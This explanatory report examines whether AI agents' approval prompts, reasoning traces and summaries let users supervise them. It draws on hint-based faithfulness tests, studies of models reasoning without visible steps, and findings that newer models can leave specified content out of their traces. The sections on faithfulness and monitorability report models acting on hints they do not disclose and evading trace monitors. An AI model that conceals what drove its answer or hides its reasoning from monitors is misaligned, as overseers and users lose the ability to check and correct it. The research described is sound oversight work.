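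The researchers then built a new display around requirements and assumptions and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer than people who missed one with the old display. These results are imprecise because the study was so small, but they give a reason not to judge a display by how quickly or comfortably people can review it.

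Users may not know when they have stopped checking. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which includes interviews with 12 people about their everyday use of AI, reports that interviewees could describe paying less attention but might not notice it at the time. So asking people whether they are supervising an agent is a poor way to find out.

Software developers often check an agent's result instead of following its process. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that some treat passing tests as a guarantee that the agent's code is correct. This saves them a lot of reading, but the tests cover only the mistakes that somebody thought to test for.

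### Approvals and interruptions in real use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people supervise agents outside a laboratory. Much of it concerns Claude Code, a programming agent that by default asks for permission before each action. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it take every action without asking in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

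Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

That is plausible, but an interruption isn't always a correction. In 32% of cases people stopped the agent to supply missing technical context or correct it, and in 17% they stopped it because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also have given it harder tasks. The records don't show how many bad actions went through without an interruption, which one would need to know to judge the oversight.

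The same analysis found that, across agents other companies had built on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks showed some sign of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. People say they want more explanation for complex requests, yet they seem to supervise the individual actions less. One likely reason is that a long task has too many actions to approve one at a time.

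On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Other reasons included clarifying a vague or incomplete request (13%) and getting approval for an action (11%).

Asking more questions on complex tasks is a good sign only if Claude asks the right ones, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments. Claude also classified the data for this analysis, and it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The data come mostly from programming, where people can test the result, and end in early 2026.

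Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that people approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. This doesn't prove carelessness, because someone who read every request would also approve 93% of them if the other 7% were bad. But frequent requests encourage people to stop reading. The software developer Simon Willison calls this "confirmation fatigue" and argues that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make agents safe.

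Anthropic has since added a more autonomous mode to Claude Code. InfoQ's *Inside Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026) reports that this mode needs human approval only at selected checkpoints for sensitive operations. In a sample of Anthropic's usage data, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. An agent that asked for approval only for those would interrupt the user eight times in a thousand actions, and the user would be more likely to read each request properly. Some reversible actions are also harmful, such as sharing a private file for an hour, so reversibility can't be the only test.

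### Approval, notice or neither

A request for approval is worth the interruption when the next action would be costly or hard to undo and the user can judge it from what is on the screen. For the Vienna trip, that is just before the payment. "Book a hotel" in the original plan gives the traveller almost nothing to check, while "Pay €180 for two nights from 14 June, no refund, an hour from the centre" includes the facts that could change their mind.

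Asking the user to approve a plan at the start makes sense when the agent could read the request in more than one way and a wrong reading would waste a lot of work. If "a weekend in Vienna" could mean leaving on Friday or on Saturday, one question about the dates will help more than a detailed plan that the traveller has to proofread. A simple request seldom needs this step, unless the stakes are high. Setting an alarm takes less effort than checking a plan for setting it. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people who could edit the alarm plan often made it worse.

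A notice is enough when the user might have chosen differently but can easily reverse the agent's choice. For example, the agent can report "I compared only trains, not flights" and keep working, as long as the traveller can change this without starting again. A few notices about prices, dates and assumptions would cover the kind of mistake the aquarium users missed, but a notice for every choice would bring back the problem of the long trace.

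Watching an agent work is oversight only if the person can recognize a mistake and stop the agent before it does harm. A traveller who sees the agent search for the wrong weekend can do both. But a traveller who watches it compare fares on an unfamiliar website may think the process looks sensible and not realize that a fare excludes luggage. If the agent then pays without asking, watching will not have changed the outcome.

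## Measurements of whether the displayed reasoning reflects the model's work

A reasoning trace may leave out whatever decided the answer, so a user who checks the trace may not see it. When researchers plant a misleading hint in a question, models often follow it without mentioning it. Written steps seem to matter more to the answer on hard questions than on easy ones, but the strongest models of late 2026 can solve fairly hard problems without writing any steps. A trace can still be useful if its steps are enough to prove the answer, as in arithmetic.

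Suppose the traveller tells the assistant that a colleague loved one of the five hotels in Vienna. The assistant chooses that hotel, and its trace mentions only the price and location. The traveller checks both and finds no mistake. But if the colleague's opinion decided the choice, the traveller still doesn't know why the assistant chose that hotel.

### The hint test

Nobody can look inside a model and simply read off what determined an answer, so researchers add an influence themselves and see whether the model mentions it. The best-known version comes from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. It uses multiple-choice questions and works like this:

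1. The model answers a question with no hint. Say it picks B.
2. The researchers ask the same question again and add a hint that points to C, such as a professor's opinion.
3. If the model now picks C, they count the answer as influenced. If it stays with B or moves to D, they leave the case out.
4. For each influenced answer, they check whether the model acknowledged the hint in its trace.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the influence in 25% of its influenced answers, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. The rates were lower on harder questions. Both models date from early 2025, so these figures don't describe current assistants.

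In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the test on 12 more recent or comparable models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions from MMLU (a broad range of exam questions) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). The hints always pointed to a wrong option. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint.

| Hint | What the model read | Influenced answers | Acknowledged in the trace |
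|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier answer | It had chosen C in a previous conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| Expert opinion | A Stanford professor believes the answer is C | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | A tag beside the question gives C as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grading system | The automatic grader expects C | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Leaked answer key | Someone obtained C from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

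The average was 69.7%, with a range from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The two hints that models acknowledged least are also the most like ordinary conversation, because people often tell an assistant what an expert thinks, and a long chat contains many of the assistant's own earlier answers.

The five hints appeared in 29,880 runs. In 3,115 of them, about one in ten, the model adopted a wrong answer from the hint without acknowledging the hint in its trace.

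DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier 39%, but this is not good evidence that models have become much more honest since early 2025. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and that DeepSeek R1 may have changed. Scores also depend heavily on the choice of judge. When Young used keyword matching followed by a panel of three other models, Qwen3.5-27B's score rose from 68.3% to 98.9%, and its rank rose from seventh to first.

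The test also covers only influences that a researcher thought to plant, and models may treat helpful influences differently from harmful ones. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An unmentioned helpful hint does less damage, but it can make the model seem better at logic than it is.

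### Hints that appear in the trace but not in the answer

Many users never see the trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorts 10,506 influenced answers by where the model mentioned the hint.

| | Mentioned in the answer | Not mentioned in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the trace | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Not mentioned in the trace | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The hint appeared in about a third of the answers in these cases and in 88% of the traces. These are keyword counts, so they include traces in which the model mentioned the professor without acknowledging that the professor's opinion had affected its answer. In Young's data, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its traces and in none of its answers.

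OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found a similar gap on a wider range of tasks. One model read another's output and predicted, for example, whether the other had used a hint or cheated on a coding task. In almost every setting, the monitoring model did much better with the trace than with only the answers and actions. It did very poorly on a task about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, which fits the low figure for expert opinions in Young's test.

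The researchers also asked the model afterwards whether it had used the hint. The reply helped show whether it had, but the new trace the model wrote before replying helped more. A traveller who asks "did my colleague's opinion affect your choice?" normally gets only the reply. These results are preliminary and come from older models, the newest being GPT-5 Thinking, but they are a reason not to treat a later explanation as a substitute for the trace.

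### Written steps on easy and hard questions

A different kind of test measures whether the model needed its written steps. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares the answer a model has settled on with the answer a reader could infer from the text so far. The researchers estimated the model's answer at regular points in the trace, either by stopping the model and forcing it to answer or by using a probe, a small program that predicts the answer from the model's internal activity. They also had another model infer the answer from the same part of the trace.

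If the probe can identify the final answer near the beginning of the trace and the reader can't until near the end, much of the text in between is for show. The paper calls such reasoning performative and measures it by comparing how quickly the probe's accuracy and the reader's rise. A score near 0 means they rise together. DeepSeek R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond.

MMLU questions mostly call for recall, while GPQA Diamond questions more often need several dependent steps, so comparing the two is close to comparing simple and complex requests. A model asked for the capital of Austria may have the answer "Vienna" before it writes anything, in which case the reasoning it displays plays no part in producing the answer. On a problem with many steps, the model is more likely to work out the answer as it writes.

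Two other papers find that how much a model's answer depends on its trace varies with the task. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) estimates how often individual written steps were necessary for the answer in 16 models. For Grok-4 in its reasoning mode, the figure was 1.4% when it labelled the sentiment of short texts and 48% on medical questions, which require combining several findings. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek R1 relied on their steps more consistently, so the model matters as well as the type of request. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) plants errors in a trace and checks whether the model carries them through to its answer. It also concludes that how much the trace determines the answer depends on the difficulty of the task.

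This result seems to contradict Yanda Chen and colleagues' finding that models acknowledged hints less often on harder questions, but the tests measure different things. A model may need every step it writes and still leave out a hint that influenced its answer, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is C. On a hard question, it may also have less knowledge of its own to rely on instead of the hint.

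*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) makes the distinction precise. Call the prompt P, the trace C and the answer A. In faithful reasoning, the relevant information goes from the prompt into the trace and from there to the answer (P → C → A). In unfaithful reasoning, some of it can take a shortcut from the prompt straight to the answer (P → A). The trace is complete if

I(P; A | C) ≈ 0,

where I is the conditional mutual information, or how much the prompt still tells a reader about the answer once the reader knows the trace. If a trace treats B and C as equally good and the model picks C, a reader who has seen the professor's opinion in the prompt can predict the choice better than one who hasn't. That trace is incomplete.

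A trace can also contain all the reasoning needed to derive the answer even though the model never relied on it, and a reader couldn't tell this from the text. Measures of readability don't detect it either. For example, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores whether a person can follow a trace and whether it includes all the necessary reasoning, and treats faithfulness as a separate property.

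Studies conflict on whether longer traces are more faithful. Yanda Chen and colleagues found that traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer, but in the OpenAI evaluations, models became easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. Young saw no consistent relationship, but compared typical lengths across models, which can't show whether a particular model's longer traces are more faithful. Users therefore have no good reason to treat a long trace as more or less faithful than a short one.

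### Hard problems without written reasoning

"Hard" here means hard for the model, and what is hard for models has changed quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests new models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, including models' need to write things down.

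AISI gave models maths problems and had them answer without written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The best earlier model had solved problems rated at about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the models took.

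The result shows what GPT-6 Astra can do without a trace, not how often it leaves reasoning out of the traces it writes. But there were already signs of a change in ordinary traces. In September, safety researchers said that the model was doing less of its reasoning in visible text, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. In a 2025 paper, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-authors had asked developers to report this kind of change.

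OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower perplexity could reason better without a trace, as could models with certain changes to their architecture. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text, a task it learns before it is trained as an assistant. Companies want better predictions for many other reasons, so they are likely to get more unwritten reasoning as well. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence for the link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning, and asks all the leading companies to publish figures for both.

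The same OpenAI study also covers how well a model can control what it writes in its trace. Control improved with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, and with training on text written by other models. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026) had presented poor control as reassuring. AISI has since found that newer models are better at leaving specified content out of a trace when told to, although they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI's tests used explicit instructions, so they don't measure how often models leave content out in normal use.

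OpenAI calls both properties imperfect proxies, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. AISI's measurements suggest a similar trend. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties they track are weakening faster than they had expected.

The decline may be avoidable. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Bakker and Anwar describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model for writing traces that are informative about its output. This stage helped in three models whose traces had become less informative during earlier training, and in others it made the trace more relevant to the final answer. They haven't shown that it works on the largest models. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, warns that training the trace directly could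 make it reflect the model's decisions less faithfully.

This makes the result from *Reasoning Theater* less reassuring for users. DeepSeek R1 needed its written steps to answer graduate-level science questions, but the same questions may be easy for a newer model. Planning a weekend in Vienna involves many steps that depend on each other, but the latest assistants may be able to work out much of the plan before they write anything.

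### What summaries leave out

Most users of the leading assistants see a summary of the model's reasoning, and summarizing can remove further information. Little research has measured how much is lost. The best available figures come from *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), which is mainly about a security weakness but also compares some hidden traces with the summaries users saw.

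On programming problems, Claude's hidden reasoning was about five times as long as the summary. Summaries are meant to be shorter, so this alone isn't a fault. More worryingly, one summary from a set of competition maths problems covered only the end of the reasoning. That part was about how to format the answer, so the summary contained no mathematics.

In the same set, Claude Opus 4.8 stated the answer before deriving it in 9 of 18 traces. It may have worked out the answer without writing down the steps, or it may have remembered the answer, since the problems came from a 2025 competition and had been public for over a year. If a summary kept the derivation and dropped the early answer, the reader would wrongly conclude that the steps had led to the result. The set has only 18 traces, all on competition maths, so the share could be very different for everyday requests.

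Mentions of a hint can be lost in both the trace and the summary, and these losses compound. Suppose a model acknowledges a hint in 70% of the traces where it matters, and the summary keeps half of those acknowledgements. Even a user who reads every summary closely will learn of the hint in only 35% of cases. A summarizing model might omit a passing remark about a colleague's taste in hotels as an unimportant detail.

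Companies have good reasons to show summaries anyway. A raw trace can be too long for most people to read, and a company may not want competitors to train their own models on it. Showing only a summary may also help keep the trace faithful. OpenAI describes the trace as a private workspace where the model can write anything without being punished. If every user saw that workspace, the company would be under pressure to train the model to keep it tidy and polite, and the position paper's warning about training the trace would apply. A summary lets the company show something presentable and leave the original alone, but users can't compare the two.

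### When an unfaithful trace is still useful

Whether the displayed steps reflect the model's work matters little if they prove the answer. In the earlier example of a €250 hotel bill for three nights and a cleaning fee, the model may have guessed the total and written the working afterwards, but the working is still correct. Fok and Weld make the same point about a mathematician who guesses a result and proves it later. The user only has to check that the calculation is valid and the prices are right.

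The choice of hotel is different because true statements can support more than one answer. One hotel is the cheapest, another is the most central, and a third has the best reviews, so an assistant could write an accurate paragraph in favour of any of them. The colleague's opinion can therefore decide which paragraph the traveller reads, and checking the steps will not reveal this influence because every step can be true.

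| Request | What the user can check | What the user takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Convert 12 miles to kilometres | The conversion factor and the multiplication | Nothing that affects the answer |
| Add up the cost of the trip | The sum, and each price against the seller's page | Whether the list of costs is complete |
| Write a short program | The results of tests | Anything the tests don't cover |
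| Choose one of five hotels | The price and location of each | What tipped the choice |
| Confirm that it compared every train | A record of its searches, if it shows one | The whole claim, if it doesn't |

Users can rely on the displayed reasoning when they can follow its steps and those steps, if correct, allow only one answer. The complexity of a request doesn't determine whether it meets these conditions.

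Most complex requests mix steps that the user can check with judgements that the user can't. In the Vienna plan, the traveller can check the dates and the total but has to trust the choice of hotel. The traveller could make that choice checkable, for example by asking for the cheapest hotel within 20 minutes of the centre. Another option is a hint test, which means asking again in a new conversation without mentioning the colleague and seeing whether the assistant recommends the same hotel. A different answer could be chance, since models don't always repeat their answers. But if the assistant recommends the hotel only when the traveller mentions the colleague, the stated reasons about price and location probably don't fully explain the choice.

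## What assistants in use show, and how they adjust it to the request

ChatGPT can reason for longer about a hard request, but the user doesn't necessarily see more of the reasoning. In records of real conversations, people have more trouble with answers to research questions than with answers to simple lookups, though the records can't show who read the reasoning. An assistant could automatically show more reasoning for complex requests. The main danger is that it will mistake a hard request for an easy one. It may then think too little and also hide the reasoning that would let the user notice.

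### Thinking levels in ChatGPT

In late November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* listed five levels of thinking.

| Level | Intended use or amount of thinking | Paid plans that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Instant | Everyday questions | All |
| Medium | Standard thinking | Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise |
| High | Extended thinking | Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise |
| Extra High | The most thinking available from the GPT-6 Sol model | Pro, Business, Enterprise |
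| Pro | Difficult tasks and long workflows | Pro, Business, Enterprise |

People on the free plan and the cheap Go plan get Instant answers and can select "Think" for harder questions. Subscribers to the paid plans in the table choose a level with a slider, so they have to judge how hard the question is. Business customers also have a setting that lets ChatGPT add thinking automatically while Instant is selected.

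These levels control how long the model reasons, not what appears on the screen. An earlier OpenAI help page, *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, did tie the display to the user's selection. If the user selected Thinking, ChatGPT displayed a "Thinking trace" even when the reasoning was short. If the user selected Instant and ChatGPT switched to Thinking by itself, it might not display brief reasoning. ("Thinking trace" is OpenAI's name for the display; as described earlier, the company withholds the raw trace.) The policy makes some sense, since a person who asks for more thinking is probably more interested in seeing it.

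TechRadar's *ChatGPT just made it easier to pick the right model* described two other features from the GPT-5.5 period. Thinking sometimes began with a short preamble, and users could add instructions while the model was still reasoning. A traveller who noticed the wrong weekend in a preamble could correct it before the answer arrived.

GPT-6 makes the boundary between reasoning and answer less clear. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), it can begin an answer while it is still reasoning or using tools, then add more findings. This shortens the wait, but a traveller might book the first hotel in the answer before the answer adds that the hotel is an hour from the centre.

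GPT-6 can also choose a layout to suit the question, such as a side-by-side comparison or a calculator. This changes the answer rather than the reasoning, but it may help people check a complex answer more than seeing the reasoning would. For example, readers can compare two contracts more easily in a table than in several paragraphs about how the model compared them.

For the largest tasks, GPT-6 Pro can divide the work among several agents. The user can follow their progress in the conversation and open each completed task to see what the agent did. In voice conversations, ChatGPT says briefly that it is searching, much like the car assistant's spoken updates.

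### How much a model reasons and how much it shows

There are several ways to vary the amount of reasoning, and only some of them affect what the user sees.

| Mechanism | Who or what decides | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Effort setting | The user | How long the model reasons |
| Routing | Software that assigns each request to a faster or slower model | Which model answers, and usually how long it reasons |
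| Adaptive thinking | The model itself | Whether it reasons first, and for how long |
| Collapsed panel | The user, by opening it | What is on the screen |
| Learned preferences | The assistant, from the user's past behaviour | What it shows, how often it asks, or both |

Claude uses adaptive thinking, so it may skip reasoning for a simple request. An open-weight model such as DeepSeek R1 gives the most freedom over how much reasoning to show, because whoever runs it has the whole trace.

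The amount of reasoning an assistant does and the amount it shows can move in opposite directions. An assistant might reason for several pages and show one line, or write three lines of reasoning and show all of them. A reader can't tell from the length of a short summary how much the model reasoned.

Waiting time isn't a dependable guide either. OpenAI's *Model release notes* (2026) warn that thinking times are not directly comparable between models, because the company tunes each one separately. ChatGPT may also switch to another available model when a subscriber reaches a limit on thinking, regardless of the request. On the $200 Pro plan, for example, ChatGPT switches someone who uses up the weekly allowance for GPT-6 Pro to an older model at Medium, so the same question might get less thought after the switch.

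### An agent that estimates the size of a task

To adjust effort automatically, a system has to estimate how hard the request is. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (Yin and Feng, 2026) studies how an agent that edits software could do this. In the paper's opening example, a user wants the second of two email links on a website to have the same icon as the first. A cautious agent may reread much of the project before changing two lines.

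Their alternative, called E3, has three stages:

1. Estimate the size of the task from its wording and, if necessary, one quick search.
2. Make the smallest set of changes that should work.
3. Check the result, and widen the search only if the check fails.

They measured wasted effort as

(actual cost − lowest possible cost) / lowest possible cost,

where cost combines time, tokens, tool calls and files read. The lowest possible cost for the icon was 6.0. An agent that read everything first spent 66.8, which gives a waste score of about 10. E3 spent 9.5, for a score of about 0.6.

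The main test had 121 editing tasks, from changes in a single file to changes across a whole project.

| Strategy | Tasks completed | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read everything first | 100% | 122.9 |
| Follow the same short routine every time | 66.9% | 17.2 |
| Search, then read further if several files are involved | 100% | 22.1 |
| E3 | 100% | 18.6 |
| Lowest possible cost | 100% | 11.7 |

E3 cost 85% less than reading everything, but Yin and Feng included that strategy as a worst case. It cost 16% less than the more sensible strategy in the third row. Both figures come from a simulator that contained no language model.

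A small test with a real model, GPT-4o, showed a weaker effect. The model did five tasks, three times with each set of instructions. With the E3 instructions it used 18% fewer tokens than when told to be thorough, and only 4% fewer than with ordinary instructions. GPT-4o rarely read far more than it needed, even when told to read everything first.

The most important result for disclosure is how E3 performed when its estimate was wrong. Eighteen of the simulated tasks sounded small but required a change in a file that a simple search wouldn't find. E3 completed all 18 with its third stage but failed them all without it, which lowered its overall success rate to 85.1%. Yin and Feng then reworded the instructions to mislead the estimator, which underestimated a third of the tasks. E3 still completed every task, and its average cost rose by only 8.7%.

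A poor estimate therefore does little harm if a later check exposes it. Software often has tests that can do this, but a hotel recommendation has no equivalent. The study also concerns how much an agent does rather than how much of its reasoning it shows. An assistant that hides its reasoning because a task looks easy needs some other way to find out that it was wrong.

### Learning what a user wants to see

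An assistant could learn each person's preferences instead of applying one rule to everyone. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 31 preference settings. Some users want to know which tool the agent will use and why, while others want it to work silently. Users can also prefer to confirm every action, to confirm a group of actions once, or not to be asked. In one setting, called "layered" presentation, the agent gives a summary first and details on request.

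GPT-4.1 simulated users who each had one of the 31 preferences and hinted at it through their behaviour without stating it. The researchers tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 283 tasks. Depending on the condition, the agent received either an earlier conversation from which it could infer the preference or only general instructions. The same four models then rated the conversations from 1 to 5.

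When the agents had the earlier conversation, their average rating for matching the user's preference rose from 3.28 to 3.88, or 18.5%. Ratings of the user's experience rose by 7.6%. The gain in matching preferences ranged from 4.1% to 32.2% across models. For most models, ratings improved the most for preferences about transparency. The agents also chose the right tools slightly more often.

The earlier conversation may not account for all of the improvement, because the instructions also differed in other ways. For example, only the agents that received it were told that they would lose marks for unnecessary messages and confirmations. Five volunteers rated 20 of the conversations, and their average ratings correlated with the AI judges' at between 0.52 and 0.78, depending on the quality being rated. This is some evidence that the AI judges were reasonable, but the check was small and the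 study had no real users.

Each simulated user also had a single preference. Real people may want an agent to set alarms silently but ask before it sends money, and an assistant that learns from fifty alarms that a person dislikes confirmations could then send a payment without asking. Silence may also be unsafe even for users who prefer it. Li and colleagues measured whether agents suited their users, but not whether those users noticed more mistakes.

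### Requests that lead people to ask again

Records of real conversations show which requests give people trouble. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) analysed more than 84,000 conversations about finance and health from July to October 2025. The users lived in the United States and were paid to share their chat histories, nearly all from ChatGPT.

The researchers looked for two signs of difficulty. The first was a user repeating or rephrasing an earlier request, which they detected by comparing the words in the two messages. The second was a user saying that an answer was confusing (for example, "I don't get your answer"), which they detected with a trained classifier.

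The table gives odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means that the sign of difficulty was more common when the conversation included that kind of request, after adjustment for the topic, the assistant and some features of the text. For example, if 20% of conversations without that kind of request contained a repeated request, an odds ratio of 2.13 would mean that about 35% of otherwise similar conversations with it did. An asterisk marks a result that could easily be due to chance.

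| Kind of request | Finance: asked again | Finance: found answer confusing | Health: asked again | Health: found answer confusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple lookup | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Comparing options | 1.36 | 1.81 | 1.44 | 0.90* |
| Analysing personal finances or health data | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.61 | 2.01 |
| Complex research | 2.13 | 1.28 | 1.71 | 1.22* |
| Learning about a subject | 1.80 | 2.57 | 0.99* | 1.31 |

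Simple lookups caused less trouble on every measure, and complex research led people to ask again more often. But complexity is only part of the explanation. In finance, people were most likely to be confused when trying to learn about a subject, and an unfamiliar idea can be hard to understand even if explaining it takes few steps.

The analysis doesn't adjust for the number of messages, so research conversations may contain more repeated requests partly because they are longer. Some people may also repeat a request because they want another version, not because they are having difficulty. Wang and colleagues treat both signs as indicators of difficulty rather than direct measures of mental effort.

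Longer answers did not generally cause more problems. In finance, each extra word in the average answer lowered the odds of a repeated request by about 0.3%, so 100 extra words lowered them by roughly a quarter (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰). Short answers may have left out something the user needed.

The effect of length also depended on how the answer was written. In finance conversations, longer answers went with less confusion when they contained few nouns, verbs and adjectives relative to other words, and with more confusion when they contained many. Even among answers with short words and sentences, the longer ones were more likely to confuse people. Wang and colleagues suggest thinking of a "complexity budget", in which the right length depends on the other demands an answer makes.

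The study measured answers, not displayed reasoning, but it suggests a problem with showing more reasoning for complex requests. People already have more trouble with the answers to these requests, and a dense summary above the answer would give them more to work through.

### Visible reasoning and the next message

Biswas and Lin come closer to the question of displayed reasoning. They analysed 489,283 answers, each paired with the user's next message, from two collections. ShareChat contains conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that users made public. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share for research.

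In about three-quarters of the pairs, the user responded to something that could be checked. People checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of those cases and otherwise carried on. The results for answers with saved reasoning text differed between the collections:

| Collection | Checks relative to acceptances | Challenges relative to acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| ShareChat | 32% higher with reasoning | 50% higher with reasoning |
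| WildChat | No clear difference | 14% lower with reasoning |

Reasoning may have helped ShareChat users notice mistakes, but there are other explanations. A model that varies the length of its reasoning will produce more of it for hard questions, which it is also more likely to get wrong. Biswas and Lin adjusted for the model, the topic and the length of the answer, but not for the difficulty of the question. People may also be more inclined to publish conversations in which they caught an assistant making a mistake. The two collections gave opposite results, so we can't tell from the study whether visible reasoning makes people more critical.

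Answers in these records seldom came with something the user could check. About 32% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, though a manual check suggests the figure should be nearer 21%. Only 1.3% contained a web address, but some links may have appeared on the user's screen without being saved in the record.

The same problem affects reasoning panels. The saved records include the reasoning text the model produced, but they don't show whether the user opened the panel, read the text or clicked on any sources. A company could count how often people open its panel, but that count wouldn't distinguish someone who checked each step from someone who glanced at the first line.

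People also keep many of their reactions to themselves. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,058 people to chat with an AI about their own tasks and privately note their thoughts about each message. An AI judge rated how well the user's next message conveyed their reaction to the previous answer, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The average rating was 2.00. The private notes revealed 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, compared with 450 in the messages.

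Usually people continued with the task, whatever they had thought of the answer. Many of the replies that Biswas and Lin count as acceptance could therefore have come from people with some doubts. Writing down their thoughts may have made the participants more critical than usual, so the gap between thoughts and messages could be smaller in ordinary use. It still matters for assistants that learn preferences from conversations, because one that relied on messages alone would have missed more than half of the dissatisfaction in Jin and colleagues' data.

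### A disclosure rule for three requests

An assistant could combine complexity, stakes and verifiability in a simple rule:

1. If the next action is costly or hard to undo, show the facts that the user can check and wait for approval.
2. If the answer depends on several steps or judgements, show the ones that decided it and keep the rest behind a button.
3. Otherwise, give only the answer, with the working available on request.

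In each case, verifiability determines which details to include. The table applies the rule to three requests.

| | Convert 12 miles to kilometres | Choose between two broadband contracts | Pay an electrician €480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Low | High | Low |
| Stakes | Low | Moderate | High |
| What the user can check | The conversion factor and the multiplication | Prices and terms, against the contracts | The amount and account number, against the invoice |
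| What to show | "19.3 km" | A table of costs and terms, with the reason for the choice | The payee, account number and amount |
| Wait for approval? | No | Not for the comparison, but before signing | Yes |

Suppose contract A costs €30 a month for 24 months, with no way to leave early. Contract B costs €25 a month for the first year and €40 a month for the second, but the customer can leave after 12 months. Over two years, A costs 24 × €30 = €720 and B costs 12 × €25 + 12 × €40 = €780. A customer who moves house after a year would pay €300 in total for B but €720 for A.

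The most useful summary is therefore a small table with these totals, links to the relevant clauses, and one sentence: "A is cheaper if you stay for two years, and B is cheaper if you leave after one." The user can check the figures and supply the missing fact, how long they expect to stay.

A long explanation of why the electrician is owed money could distract the user from a wrong digit in the payment's account number.

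### When the system misjudges difficulty

Suppose the user asks "which contract is cheaper?" and the system treats this as a simple lookup. It compares €30 with €25 and answers "B". But B costs €60 more for a customer who stays for two years. Because the system classed the question as easy, it reasoned too little and showed no summary in which the user might have noticed the second-year price.

The GPT-5.5 display policy carried a similar risk. When ChatGPT switched to Thinking by itself, users might not see brief reasoning. Reasoning can be brief because the question is easy or because the model has overlooked something.

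Some invented numbers illustrate how much damage an assistant could do by mistaking complex requests for lookups. Suppose it receives 100 contract comparisons, recognizes 85 as complex and mistakes 15 for lookups. It gets 10% of the 85 wrong, and its summary lets users catch half of those errors. It gets 40% of the 15 wrong, and users, who see only the answer, catch 10% of those errors.

| | Requests | Wrong answers | Mistakes that users miss |
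|---|---|---|---|
| Recognized as complex | 85 | 8.5 | 4.25 |
| Mistaken for lookups | 15 | 6 | 5.4 |

The 15 misjudged requests leave more undetected mistakes than the other 85 combined. Treating a simple request as complex usually does less harm. If the system does this with a unit conversion, the user loses some time and may raise a false alarm, but can still see the answer.

The stakes of a request can be just as hard to judge. If someone asks for 2.5 ml in teaspoons, the assistant may not know whether they are baking a cake or measuring a child's medicine.

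The rule is more reliable for the payment because the assistant can ask for approval whenever it is about to use a payment tool, without estimating difficulty. If the user knows two electricians called Huber, the account number might reveal a mix-up that "Pay Huber €480?" will not. Automatic approval requests have to be limited to a narrow set of actions to avoid confirmation fatigue.

For the contracts, the assistant could apply the third stage of E3 by reasoning for longer and showing the totals when there is a sign of trouble, such as the user asking again or writing "are you sure?". But people often keep their doubts to themselves, and a customer who believes that B is cheaper has no doubt to express, so they are also unlikely to move the thinking slider or open a panel.

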